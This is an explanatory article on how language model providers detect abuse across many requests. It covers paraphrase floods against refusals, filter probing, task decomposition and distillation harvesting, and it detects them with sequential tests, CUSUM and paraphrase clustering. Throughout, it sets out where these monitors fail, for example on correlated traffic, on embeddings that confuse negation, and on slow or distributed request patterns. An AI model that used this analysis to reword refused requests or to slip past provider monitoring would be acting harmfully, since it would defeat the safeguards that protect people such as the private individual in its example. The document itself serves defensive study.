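# Detecting misuse of language model services from patterns across many requests

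## What a behavioural abuse profile looks for

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft sell access to large language models, programs that answer written requests, and their terms forbid certain uses. Providers usually check for violations with a filter that reads one request at a time. Some abuse passes the filter because no single request is objectionable, so providers also look at what one customer sends over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt that begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data and fully explained reasoning.

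Anthropic published a prompt that approximates ones it had seen in campaigns to train rival models on Claude's answers. It acknowledged that the prompt may seem benign on its own, and a consultant with a sales spreadsheet might send it regularly. Anthropic objected because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

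Even an accurate filter cannot detect some abuse by reading a single prompt, because the evidence is not in the prompt. A behavioural abuse profile is a set of measurements over a stream of requests, together with a rule for when those measurements count as evidence of abuse. The rule matters as much as the measurements. For example, whether thirty thousand similar requests in a week suggest abuse depends on who else sends that many, and quite a lot of people do.

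### One request and the history behind it

A behavioural abuse profile describes a principal, the party that the provider holds responsible for a stream of requests. The principal can be a user, an API key (the credential that a program presents when it sends requests), an organisation, or a group of linked accounts. The choice of principal affects whether the volume of requests looks unusual. If a group of three hundred accounts sends thirty thousand requests, the group's total may stand out, even though an average of a hundred requests per account is unremarkable.

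Providers define the principal differently. Microsoft lets businesses that build on its Azure OpenAI service pass along an identifier for each end user, and it calculates an abuse score for each identifier, so the principal may be a person with whom Microsoft has no direct dealings. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company tries to trace suspicious reseller accounts to one organisation and act against that organisation instead of banning accounts one by one, which treats each account as part of a larger principal. The same report mentions a single account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, so one account can also represent several principals.

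A restricted request is one that the provider's policy or terms require the model to refuse or limit, such as a request for the home address of a named private person. Suppose somebody uses an API key to ask where Jane Roe of Leeds lives, and the model declines. Over the next two days, the same key sends requests for the street her house is on, driving directions to it, the address line of an invitation to her, and so on, through three thousand wordings.

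A per-request classifier is a model that judges one request, or one exchange, without the principal's history. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's own classifiers as analysing what the user writes and evaluating Claude's response before or after delivery. Such a classifier will probably stop the first question about Jane Roe. The invitation is harder to stop because people write invitations for legitimate reasons, and a few of the three thousand wordings are likely to pass. The classifier judges the last wording without considering the 2,999 before it. Even if it stopped them all, the provider would have three thousand separate refusals and no indication that they were one event.

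Stateful detection uses a stored history of the principal's requests and responses. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea for language models, after earlier work that mostly concerned image classifiers. The provider tracks a user under a stable identifier, reviews a buffer of past queries and responses, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence indicates misuse. Microsoft likewise analyses both prompts and completions for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms. Responses matter because they include refusals. In the Jane Roe case, the history makes the misuse clear because it shows one key seeking one fact about one named person in three thousand wordings, starting with a request that was refused.

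That pattern is a paraphrase flood, a large number of reworded versions of one request from one principal. A recurring suffix is the same or nearly the same closing text on many otherwise different requests. Suppose that the key asks about Jane Roe, then about a tax form, then for a poem, and that each message ends in the same sixty words. A comparison of meanings finds little in common between a poem and a tax form. A comparison of the closing strings finds the link at once. (There need be nothing sinister about the sixty words. An e-mail signature is a recurring suffix.)

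In the Jane Roe case, the filter misses evidence present in each request, but abuse can also go undetected when the filter judges every request correctly. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), an account of a tool that groups conversations by topic, reports a network of automated accounts that used similar prompt structures to write spam for search engines. No individual conversation broke the company's policy, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. Miles McCain, who co-wrote the paper, said in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that generating keywords for one's own blog is fine but doing it across a great many accounts is abuse. In Microsoft's abuse monitoring, one component likewise classifies the content of prompts and completions. A second, "abuse pattern capture", takes those classifications as one input and examines how the customer uses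 the service over time.

### Why abusers repeat themselves

The simplest reason to send many similar requests is that the first was refused. A user who is refused Jane Roe's address, and knows that a model's answer can change with the wording, rewords the request and tries again. Such a series would probably start with a refusal, stay close to the refused request, and stop when the model answers.

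Other users want to learn where a filter's limits lie, so they care more about whether a request is blocked than about the answer. Anthropic describes an AI laboratory that sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, to test which would draw out Claude's internal reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the ones that had worked. A user testing a filter this way has no reason to stop at the first success, because they also want to know which other techniques work.

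The remaining motive is to harvest outputs for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. A harvester needs many examples of one skill, which accounts for the hallmarks Anthropic lists: massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. The harvester may never meet a refusal, because the terms forbid the purpose of the traffic rather than its subject. A profile that looked only for principals who are repeatedly refused would miss Anthropic's own example, the data-analyst prompt, because nothing in that prompt calls for a refusal.

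These differences follow from the motives. No provider has published counts that confirm them, and a careless script that keeps running after finding the answer would make the first two less clear.

### Decomposition

People who split up a task also spread their abuse over many requests, but they leave a different trace. Decomposition means dividing a restricted task into different sub-questions that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines sub-requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ as a decomposition of a harmful goal *h* if all of them together can accomplish *h* but no *q*ᵢ can do so alone. A flood doesn't meet the second condition, because every wording of the Jane Roe question would deliver the address if the model answered it. The sender of a flood needs one success out of thousands of attempts, while someone who decomposes a task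 needs answers to most of the sub-questions.

Brown and colleagues cite a real case in which people sought remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model separately for cover letters and for answers to interview questions. Counting near-duplicate requests finds nothing here because the two kinds of request are too different. Request volume doesn't help much either. The harmful tasks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark divide into between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven, which is fewer than many people send in one short sitting.

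The contrast also appears in measurements on single prompts. Brown and colleagues plotted the internal activations of Llama-3-8B, an openly available model, in two dimensions. Prompts that disguise a refused question to get it answered fell near the refused questions, while decomposed sub-questions fell mostly near harmless ones. A two-dimensional plot distorts distances, so it illustrates the contrast more than it proves it, and their classifier scores are firmer evidence. They ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, a ready-made safety filter, on both kinds of prompt and computed its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. The AUC was 0.71 for the disguised questions and 0.60 for the decomposed ones, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

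A profile built to find repetition should therefore not be judged on how well it detects decomposition. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on tasks that users spread over separate sessions, proposes measuring what a user has progressively enabled the system to produce, whatever the user's intent. This requires a running judgement of the answers taken together, which counting similar requests does not provide.

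### Innocent streams that look the same

Model evaluations are the hardest case. To measure how good a model is, a team runs it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, often with the same instructions on every question. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor that searches a week of chat traffic for groups of accounts whose queries are jointly unusual. He then simulated harmless groups working through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from three or ten accounts. These groups set off the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, as often as simulated distillation did. This is unsurprising, because running a benchmark looks nearly the same from the outside as harvesting mathematics answers. The result comes from one preprint on public chat logs, and a provider's own traffic may differ.

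Data labelling produces the same pattern. A retailer that asks a model one question about each of fifty thousand customer reviews sends many requests on a narrow subject with identical instructions. With templated products, the repetition extends across users. A website that polishes cover letters adds its own instructions to each visitor's text, so thousands of strangers' requests share a suffix that none of them typed. Similar requests can also arise without such software. Khilar points out that a homework deadline leads hundreds of students to ask about the same problems.

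Software tests can look like even the Jane Roe flood. A firm that builds a people-search product has good reason to test every night that its assistant refuses to give out private addresses, and the natural test is to ask for one in many different ways. Automatic retries are easier to rule out, because a program that resends a request after a timeout normally sends the same text, while a flood consists of rewordings. But retries do inflate a simple count of requests. detection.fyi's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service* reproduces a rule by Elastic, a search and security software company, that checks the past hour's traffic every ten minutes for unusually heavy use. The rule's known false positives include unexpected system errors and legitimate business spikes.

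### The parts of a profile

Anthropic mentions "behavioral fingerprinting systems" without explaining how they work, and no provider has published a complete profile. The providers' accounts and the research papers between them point to six kinds of measurement:

- Volume is the number of requests that the principal sends in a given period, and how few subjects they cover.
- Similarity is how close the requests lie to one another in meaning, which software usually measures on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
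- Fixed fragments are passages, often at the end, that recur word for word or nearly so in requests that otherwise differ.
- Nearness to refused requests is how closely the principal's later requests resemble ones that the model or a filter has already turned down.
- Timing covers when requests arrive and when their answers finish, and whether several accounts keep a common rhythm.
- Links between accounts are the payment methods, network addresses and other metadata that accounts have in common.

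Similarity is the first measurement that comes to mind, but people can easily rely on it too much. It measures repetition and can't show intent. A person searching for Jane Roe and a firm testing its assistant can produce the same score, and a better embedding will not distinguish them because their texts really are alike.

Timing has the same weakness. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives as its main example a client program whose eight workers share forty keys. At most eight keys are busy at once, and the number hardly varies, because a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another. Forty independent customers would not produce this pattern. But a legitimate company that spreads one queue of jobs over several of its keys "looks exactly like a campaign", and Khilar concludes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but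 not why.

Khilar gives a short proof that better statistics cannot remove the difficulty. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, an innocent group sends queries that follow exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign's, independently of the rest of the week's traffic. An alarm that uses only the queries is then as likely to go off for that group as for the campaign. If it catches the campaign with probability *p*, it also raises a false alarm in at least π × *p* of all innocent weeks. A provider that tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of those weeks therefore needs π × *p* ≤ α, so *p* can be at most α/π. With α at 1% and π at 5%, the alarm catches the campaign at most one time in five. To do better, the provider needs a feature on which abusers and innocent groups differ.

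Of the six features, nearness to refused requests is the most promising, at least for detecting floods. There is no reason for requests from a labelling job to cluster around a refused one, and requests from a website that polishes cover letters seldom will. But the feature doesn't help detect a harvester, because the model answers the harvester's requests, and it makes the firm that runs the nightly test look suspicious. To clear that firm, the provider needs information from outside the requests, such as who owns the API key and what product the firm sells.

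## How weak evidence adds up over many requests

The sender of a paraphrase flood needs only one success. If each wording of the Jane Roe question has a chance *p* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Against a filter that stops 99.9% of the wordings, *p* is 0.1%, so the sender has a 63% chance of success after 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance after 3,000. If the filter let through a tenth as many, the sender would need about 30,000 attempts to reach 95%, which a script could still send. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so these figures are a rough guide.

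Each attempt also leaves a trace in the principal's history. One trace may be very weak evidence, but statisticians worked out in the 1940s how to combine such evidence and when to stop collecting it and decide.

### The weight of one request

Suppose a provider records whether each request connects a named private person with a home address. Using invented percentages, say this is true of 2% of requests from ordinary principals and 10% of requests from principals who compile such addresses in violation of the terms. The second figure is only 10% because those principals also use the model for other things. A single request of this kind is weak evidence of misuse, since many people have innocent reasons to make one, such as addressing invitations.

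The log-likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence from one request. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability under abuse to its probability under ordinary use. A request with the feature scores ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.61, and a request without it scores ln(0.90/0.98), or about −0.085. An abusive principal's total score therefore rises by an average of 0.1 × 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.085, or about 0.084, per request, while an ordinary principal's falls by an average of about 0.051.

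Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the average log-likelihood ratio is always positive under one hypothesis and negative under the other, provided that the two differ. Its size under abuse is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

If the requests are independent, the probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its requests. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the provider can keep a running total for each principal. The total tends to rise for abusers and fall for everyone else, though both trends are quite noisy. The provider can also include other measurements in the total, such as a similarity score, if it knows how often each value occurs in ordinary and in abusive traffic.

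### When to stop adding

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives the rule for when to stop collecting evidence. In the sequential probability ratio test, the provider sets an upper and a lower boundary and checks the total after every request. The provider concludes that the principal is abusive if the total reaches the upper boundary, and ordinary if it reaches the lower one. Otherwise it waits for the next request.

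The boundaries follow from the error rates the provider will accept. Let α be the share of ordinary principals it is willing to flag and β the share of abusive ones it is willing to miss. Every history that ends at the upper boundary has a likelihood ratio of at least *A*, which means it is at least *A* times as probable under abuse as under ordinary use. The total probability of these histories is therefore also at least *A* times as high under abuse. That total is the detection rate, 1 − β, under abuse and the false positive rate among principals, α, under ordinary use. So *A* can be at most (1 − β)/α, and Wald's approximation is to set it equal to that. The same reasoning puts the lower boundary at β/(1 − α).

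If the target is one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary principals, with 10% of abusers missed, the upper boundary is ln(0.9/0.00001) = ln(90,000), or about 11.4, and the lower one is about −2.3. At 0.084 per request, an abusive principal reaches the upper boundary in about 135 requests. Wald's fuller formula gives an average of about 119, because it includes the 10% of abusers whom the test clears early. Ordinary principals reach the lower boundary in about 45 requests. These boundaries are approximate, so the true false positive rate can exceed the target, but only up to 1 in 90,000.

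A stricter false-alarm target delays detection only modestly. Cutting false alarms to one in ten million raises the boundary by ln(100), about 4.6, and the abuser reaches it about 55 requests later. A weaker feature delays detection far more. If it occurs in 2% of ordinary requests and 4% of abusive ones, the average gain falls to about 0.008, and the provider needs about 1,440 requests under the original target. Shrinking the gap between the two rates to a quarter of its earlier size thus makes the wait more than ten times as long.

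Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, under the same assumptions, any test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

Attackers often scan a network by trying one address after another until a machine answers. To detect these scans, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, kept a Wald total for each outside machine that contacted a network. They assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's connections succeed and 20% of a scanner's, so each failure adds ln(4), about 1.39, and each success subtracts the same. With targets of 1% false alarms and 99% detection, four straight failures are enough to flag a machine as a scanner. In a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National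 Laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing system had flagged, after four addresses on average. It wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 ordinary machines, or 1.2%.

The 1.2% needs some caution because Jung and colleagues had no independent label for most of the machines. They sorted these into ordinary and suspect by the share of connections that failed, which is close to what the test measures, and they call their argument "nearly circular". The 122 scanners are better evidence because a different program had identified them. Portscans are also an easy case, since a scanner's attempt adds about 0.83 on average, ten times as much as a request in the address example.

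### A principal who changes midway

Wald's test stops when it reaches a verdict, but a principal that was ordinary in January may be abusive by March because somebody stole the API key or the owner sold the account. The provider could remove the lower boundary and keep adding to the total, but earlier ordinary requests would then offset later abusive ones. After 10,000 ordinary requests the total is about −513, and a thief with the key would need to make about 6,200 abusive requests to raise it to 11.4.

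CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, removes the credit. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and it amounts to Wald's total with a floor at zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*X*ₙ)), with *W*₀ = 0

Here ℓ(*X*ₙ) is the log-likelihood ratio of the *n*th request. Ordinary traffic keeps pushing the statistic back to the floor, so it is near zero when the thief starts and reaches 11.4 after roughly 135 of the thief's requests, no matter how long the account was used innocently before. Because of the floor, *W*ₙ always equals the sum of the log-likelihood ratios since the starting point that makes that sum largest, so the provider doesn't need to guess when the change happened.

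The survey by Xie and colleagues illustrates the method with a simulated stream whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, against random noise ten times that size. The change is not visible in a plot of the raw data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

Because CUSUM restarts at zero, it offers a weaker guarantee than Wald's test. Wald's test limits the share of ordinary principals it will ever flag, while CUSUM will eventually flag nearly everyone who keeps sending requests, so the useful question is how long that takes. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) gives the standard result that a threshold of ln(γ) yields an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 11.4 therefore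 guarantees an average of at least about 90,000 requests, which is more than a lifetime for somebody who sends a few hundred a year but only three weeks for a business that sends 30,000 a week.

Raising the threshold solves the arithmetic problem, again without delaying detection much. For that business to average one false alarm per century, or one per 156 million requests, the threshold must be about 18.9, which lengthens the wait to detect a real abuser from 135 requests to about 224. In practice, high thresholds haven't eliminated chance alarms. A national system in England uses CUSUM to monitor hospital death rates, with high thresholds and an adjustment for the mix of patients. Even so, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that random variation alone could have triggered about one in five of the system's alerts.

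*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to language models, but within one conversation rather than across a principal's history. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. Each turn's score is noisy, so a steady rise is easier to see in the total.

Subtracting exactly the harmless average would cause false alarms over a longer history. It leaves a harmless stream's total with no downward drift, so the total fluctuates randomly, and because it cannot fall below the floor, it tends to rise roughly with the square root of the number of turns. This may hardly matter over twenty turns, but it would over ten thousand requests, and a provider would need a baseline somewhat above the harmless average to restore the downward drift.

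### Requests that are not independent

All the figures so far depend on each request being independent evidence, which it seldom is, because requests from the same principal tend to be alike. For example, a courier firm mentions addresses constantly, while a poet may never mention one. The intraclass correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 if two requests from the same principal are no more alike than two from different principals, and 1 if each principal's requests either all have the feature or all lack it.

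Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit patients from a few clinics, because patients of one clinic resemble each other. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction: a study with *m* patients per clinic needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many patients as a simple random sample, where *r* is the correlation between patients of the same clinic. Similarly, a history of *n* requests with correlation *r* carries as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent requests.

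The loss is severe even when *r* is small. A thousand requests count as about 500 when *r* is 0.001, 91 when it is 0.01, and about 20 when it is 0.05. More volume hardly helps, because the result of the formula cannot exceed 1/*r*. With *r* at 0.05, even ten million requests from a principal would give the provider the equivalent of only 20, fewer than the 135 needed in the address example.

The ceiling exists because the provider can learn from a very long history exactly how often a principal mentions addresses, but not why. At *r* = 0.05, ordinary principals' personal rates vary around the 2% average, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The naive total drifts upwards for anyone whose personal rate is above about 5%. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions that vary, about one ordinary principal in eight is above that line. CUSUM would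 eventually flag all of them, far more than the target of one in 100,000.

(The correction strictly concerns the precision of an average, so applying it to Wald's total is an approximation. Jung and colleagues point out that dependence breaks the multiplication on which the total rests, and that the exact calculation needs the joint probability of the whole history. They also expected the usual kind of dependence, in which like follows like, to bring the total to a boundary sooner.)

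Templated products are the extreme case. Suppose the courier firm uses a model to write delivery notes, and its software puts the recipient's name and address into every request. Each request adds 1.61 to the total, which passes 11.4 at the eighth request. After a thousand delivery notes, the total is about 1,609, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10 to the power of 699. Taken at face value, that ratio would be overwhelming proof that the firm is compiling addresses in violation of the terms.

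The thousand requests reflect one decision a developer made when writing the template. With *r* at 1, they count as a single request, and the likelihood ratio is 5. The test also cannot reject both of its hypotheses. A rate of 100% is far from both the 2% expected in ordinary use and the 10% expected in abuse, but the test still favors abuse because 10% is closer.

The same problem occurred in the portscan trial. Of the 33 machines wrongly flagged, 29 were web crawlers, which fetch pages for services such as search engines, or proxies, which forward traffic from many people. Jung and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for such machines, or blocks that expire.

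A language model provider can also count each template once, or estimate *r* from customers it trusts and discount the total accordingly. Another option is to compare each principal with its own past, so that the courier's steady 100% becomes the baseline. This comparison misses an account that was abusive from its first day, and it still raises an alarm when an honest firm launches a new product.

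Such an alarm would be statistically correct, because the firm's behaviour did change, but it would not show why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* gives the example of a maternity service where 27 newborns in a year had low scores for their condition at birth, ten more than expected. The signal established that the rate had risen, but finding the cause required an investigation, which had to begin by checking that the data were accurate.

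### How far back to look

Many monitoring rules count events within a fixed period instead of keeping a running total. Suppose an abuser sends 20 requests a day, and 10% of them have the address feature. The abuser averages two such requests a day, while an ordinary principal with the same traffic averages 0.4. The two are hard to tell apart on any one day. Over thirty days, their counts are about 60 and 12, and if requests are independent, fewer than one ordinary principal in 100,000 would reach 30.

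The threshold has to change with the length of the window. A rule that flags any principal with at least ten such requests will nearly always miss this abuser over a one-day window, but over a thirty-day window it will also flag most ordinary principals with the same traffic.

In the portscan data, a short window did badly on both kinds of error. Jung and colleagues compared their running-total test with Snort, a widely used program that by default flagged any machine contacting five addresses within 60 seconds. Of 692 suspect machines, Snort flagged 28 and the running total flagged 659. Snort also wrongly flagged 57 ordinary machines, while the running total wrongly flagged 30. The suspect labels have the circularity already described, which biases the comparison in favor of the running total. But most of the machines Snort missed contacted addresses too slowly to reach five in 60 seconds.

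Xie, Moustakides and Xie note that the standard windowed likelihood test needs a window at least as long as the time it takes to detect the change. In the address example, that minimum is about 135 requests, or about a week at 20 requests a day. For the weaker feature, at 2% against 4%, the minimum is 1,440 requests, or 72 days at the same rate.

That test exists because a provider seldom knows the abusive rate in advance. The 10% in the example is a guess about people the provider has not yet seen. Xie and colleagues propose estimating the unknown rate from a short window of recent observations and using the estimate in the ordinary CUSUM recursion. The window can be much shorter than the detection delay because the running total includes the older evidence.

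Another approach needs no model of abuse. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares a window of traffic with trusted benign traffic and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than benign windows normally do. Its best statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two samples are. Across fourteen pairings of attack and normal queries, it had a high detection rate and almost no false alarms. The results depend on the benign sample, because legitimate traffic missing from it, such as a courier's delivery notes, would also look like a shift.

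Longer histories can require more storage and reduce customers' privacy. A running total is only one number per principal and feature, so it takes little space to keep for years and reveals little about what anyone wrote. But comparing requests with one another requires the texts, or at least their embeddings, and so does deciding whether an alarm was justified, which falls to an employee. A provider that looks back 72 days for those purposes must store 72 days of its customers' writing, nearly all of it from people who have done nothing wrong.

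Reviewing a longer history also picks up more innocent but unusual activity, such as a benchmark run or a burst of requests before a homework deadline. The retry formula applies to these false alarms too. If an ordinary principal has a 1% chance each month of doing something that resembles a flood, a two-year history has a 21% chance of containing at least one such month.

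## Grouping paraphrases of one request

To detect a paraphrase flood with a running total, software must count the requests that reword earlier ones. It can identify these requests only by grouping similar ones.

The software normalises the text, removes any template it recognises, turns the rest into a form it can compare, finds each request's nearest neighbours, joins neighbours into clusters, and scores the principal on those clusters. Most published measurements of these steps come from engineers working on other problems. Some remove duplicates from training data, and others run semantic caches, which store a model's answers and reuse them when a new question appears to reword an old one.

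### Cleaning the text

Normalising removes differences that don't matter. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, an early paper on finding near-copies of web pages, reduces each page to a sequence of words and ignores formatting, HTML commands and capital letters.

Grouping paraphrases is a little harder in conversations, because a user can repeat a request without typing anything. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used public chat logs to study what people do after a model refuses them. In one pool of users, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, because sending an empty message makes the model try again. An empty message has no words to match, so the software should treat it as a repeat of the request before it.

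Templates cause the opposite problem by making different requests look similar. Every request from the cover-letter website contains the same added instructions, whatever the letter is about. The provider can remove these instructions before comparing requests, at least where the website sends them in a separate field. It should keep a record of what it removed, since a repeated fragment can also be evidence.

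### Comparing words

A shingle is a run of consecutive words. "What is the home address of Jane Roe in Leeds" has ten words and therefore eight three-word shingles, from "what is the" to "roe in leeds". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either. Adding "current" before "home" gives a second question with nine shingles, six of which also occur in the first. Together the two questions have eleven distinct shingles, so their similarity is 6/11, or about 0.55. One extra word has a large effect because the text is short.

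MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts without comparing their full sets of shingles. A hash function gives every possible shingle an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the lowest number in each text. Every shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the lowest number. The two minimums match exactly when the shingle with the lowest number appears in both texts, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. With a hundred hash functions, each text has a signature of a hundred numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the similarity. If the true similarity is 0.8, the standard error is 0.04.

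For a single principal with 3,000 requests, there are about 4.5 million pairs, and a computer can check them all. A million requests from many accounts make 500 billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of that work. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. A pair with similarity *s* agrees on a given band with probability *s*ʳ, so the probability that the method finds the pair is

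1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 5 rows, the method finds 99.96% of pairs at similarity 0.8, about 47% at 0.5 and about 5% at 0.3. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which removes duplicates from multilingual training data, uses 14 bands of 8 rows. By the same formula, that finds 92% of pairs at 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. The stricter setting requires fewer comparisons and suits a team that only wants close copies. A provider looking for floods would probably prefer the looser one, because it can check each candidate pair afterwards and discard the poor matches. Checking cannot recover pairs that never became candidates, a limitation that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges in its own deduplication.

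Near-copies are common in ordinary traffic. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examined 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Exact matching classed 5.8% of them as duplicates, and MinHash with a threshold of 0.9 classed 31.3%. A rule that treated near-duplication alone as suspicious would therefore flag nearly a third of those prompts.

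The larger weakness is that real paraphrases share few words. For example, a user could ask for the same fact as the original question by writing "I'm posting a card to Jane Roe. Which street and house number do I put on the envelope?" The two questions share only the words "Jane", "Roe" and "the". They have no three-word shingle in common, so their similarity is zero. "What is the office address of Jane Roe in Leeds", which a model may well be free to answer, has a similarity of 0.45 to the original. Word overlap therefore ranks this question above a real paraphrase of the restricted one.

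### Comparing meanings

Embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, are meant to fix this. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The envelope question and the original should score high because the embedding model has learned from many texts that "which street and house number" and "home address" mean much the same.

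Embedding models group texts much better when they are trained for the task. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared methods for grouping noisy copies of the same article, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. Locality-sensitive hashing scored 73.7, and an embedding model trained for the task scored 91.5. A standard embedding model without that training scored about 70, worse than hashing. A provider that uses a general-purpose model to group abusive requests may get similarly poor results.

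Software usually finds neighbours among many embeddings by approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common design sorts the embeddings into regions in advance and compares a new one only with those in the closest few regions, so it can miss a neighbour just outside those regions. In his Stanford lectures, Leskovec (2025) describes the same tradeoff for locality-sensitive hashing, which examines only a small fraction of the data and misses some similar items. The provider can usually run an exact search within one principal's history, so the approximation matters mainly for groups that span many accounts.

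A cosine score has no fixed meaning, so a threshold that works for one embedding model and one kind of traffic has to be set again for another. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) embedded 100 harmful queries from a standard test set and found an average similarity of 0.52 between them, although they were separate requests. Using a different embedding model, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, accepted a rewording as faithful to the original at 0.60 or above. Kireyev reports a score of 0.90 for two prompts built from one template, one asking for something to say when cursing at neighbours and the other for something to say when destroying somebody's house.

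### What embeddings confuse

The most common mistake is to treat requests on the same topic as the same request. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why changing the similarity threshold doesn't fix this. If the office-address question scores at least as high against the original as the envelope question does, every threshold low enough to admit the envelope question also admits the office one. Such cases are common because changing a single constraint can change the required answer while barely changing the embedding. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily.

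Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested fixed similarity thresholds on five streams of chat, search and classification queries. At a threshold of 0.97, about 5% of all queries in the worst stream received the answer to a different question. At 0.99, the worst figure was still about 2.6%. The 0.97 threshold matched 66% of queries in a stream of chat prompts but only 0.3% in another stream.

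Stricter matching joins fewer unrelated requests but misses more paraphrases. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested matching on pairs of questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about one in ten matches joined questions that needed different answers. With a second model re-ranking the candidates and a threshold of 0.97, the share fell to 3%, but the software then found only about a fifth of the true pairs.

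Finding a fifth of the paraphrase pairs is a poor result for a cache, but it may be enough to group a flood of 3,000 wordings, because each wording has 2,999 possible partners and needs to match only some of them. If every pair had a one-in-five chance of being found, a typical wording would match about 600 others. In practice, the misses will concentrate on the most unusual wordings, some of which will match nothing.

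Embeddings also handle negation badly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences about grant funding that were identical except that one had "may be" and the other "may very well be". Their similarity was 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that with most of the models it tested, a paraphrase did not score clearly higher than a negated version of the same sentence. So "tell me where Jane Roe lives" and "do not tell me where Jane Roe lives" may well land in one cluster, although a careful developer could have written the second as an instruction.

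A harmful request can likewise have an embedding close to that of a safety-minded one. Someone asking how to keep her home address out of search results uses many of the same words as someone trying to find that address. XSTest, a set of 450 test prompts, contains many such pairs. *aiXamine* (2025) reports that the designers wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, then made minimal edits to produce unsafe contrasts, including some about privacy. The set is meant to test whether models refuse too much, but a provider could also embed the pairs and count how many its threshold would merge.

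Some of these errors depend on how strictly one defines a paraphrase. For example, "which street does Jane Roe live on" paraphrases a request for her full address only under a loose definition. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) tested paraphrase detectors on ten datasets and found trade-offs that no single dataset reveals. They also found that prompts can adjust a language model's strictness, so a language model is a sensible second check on borderline pairs. Cache engineers hesitate to add such a check because it makes the user wait, but it causes no delay if the provider looks for abuse after sending the answer.

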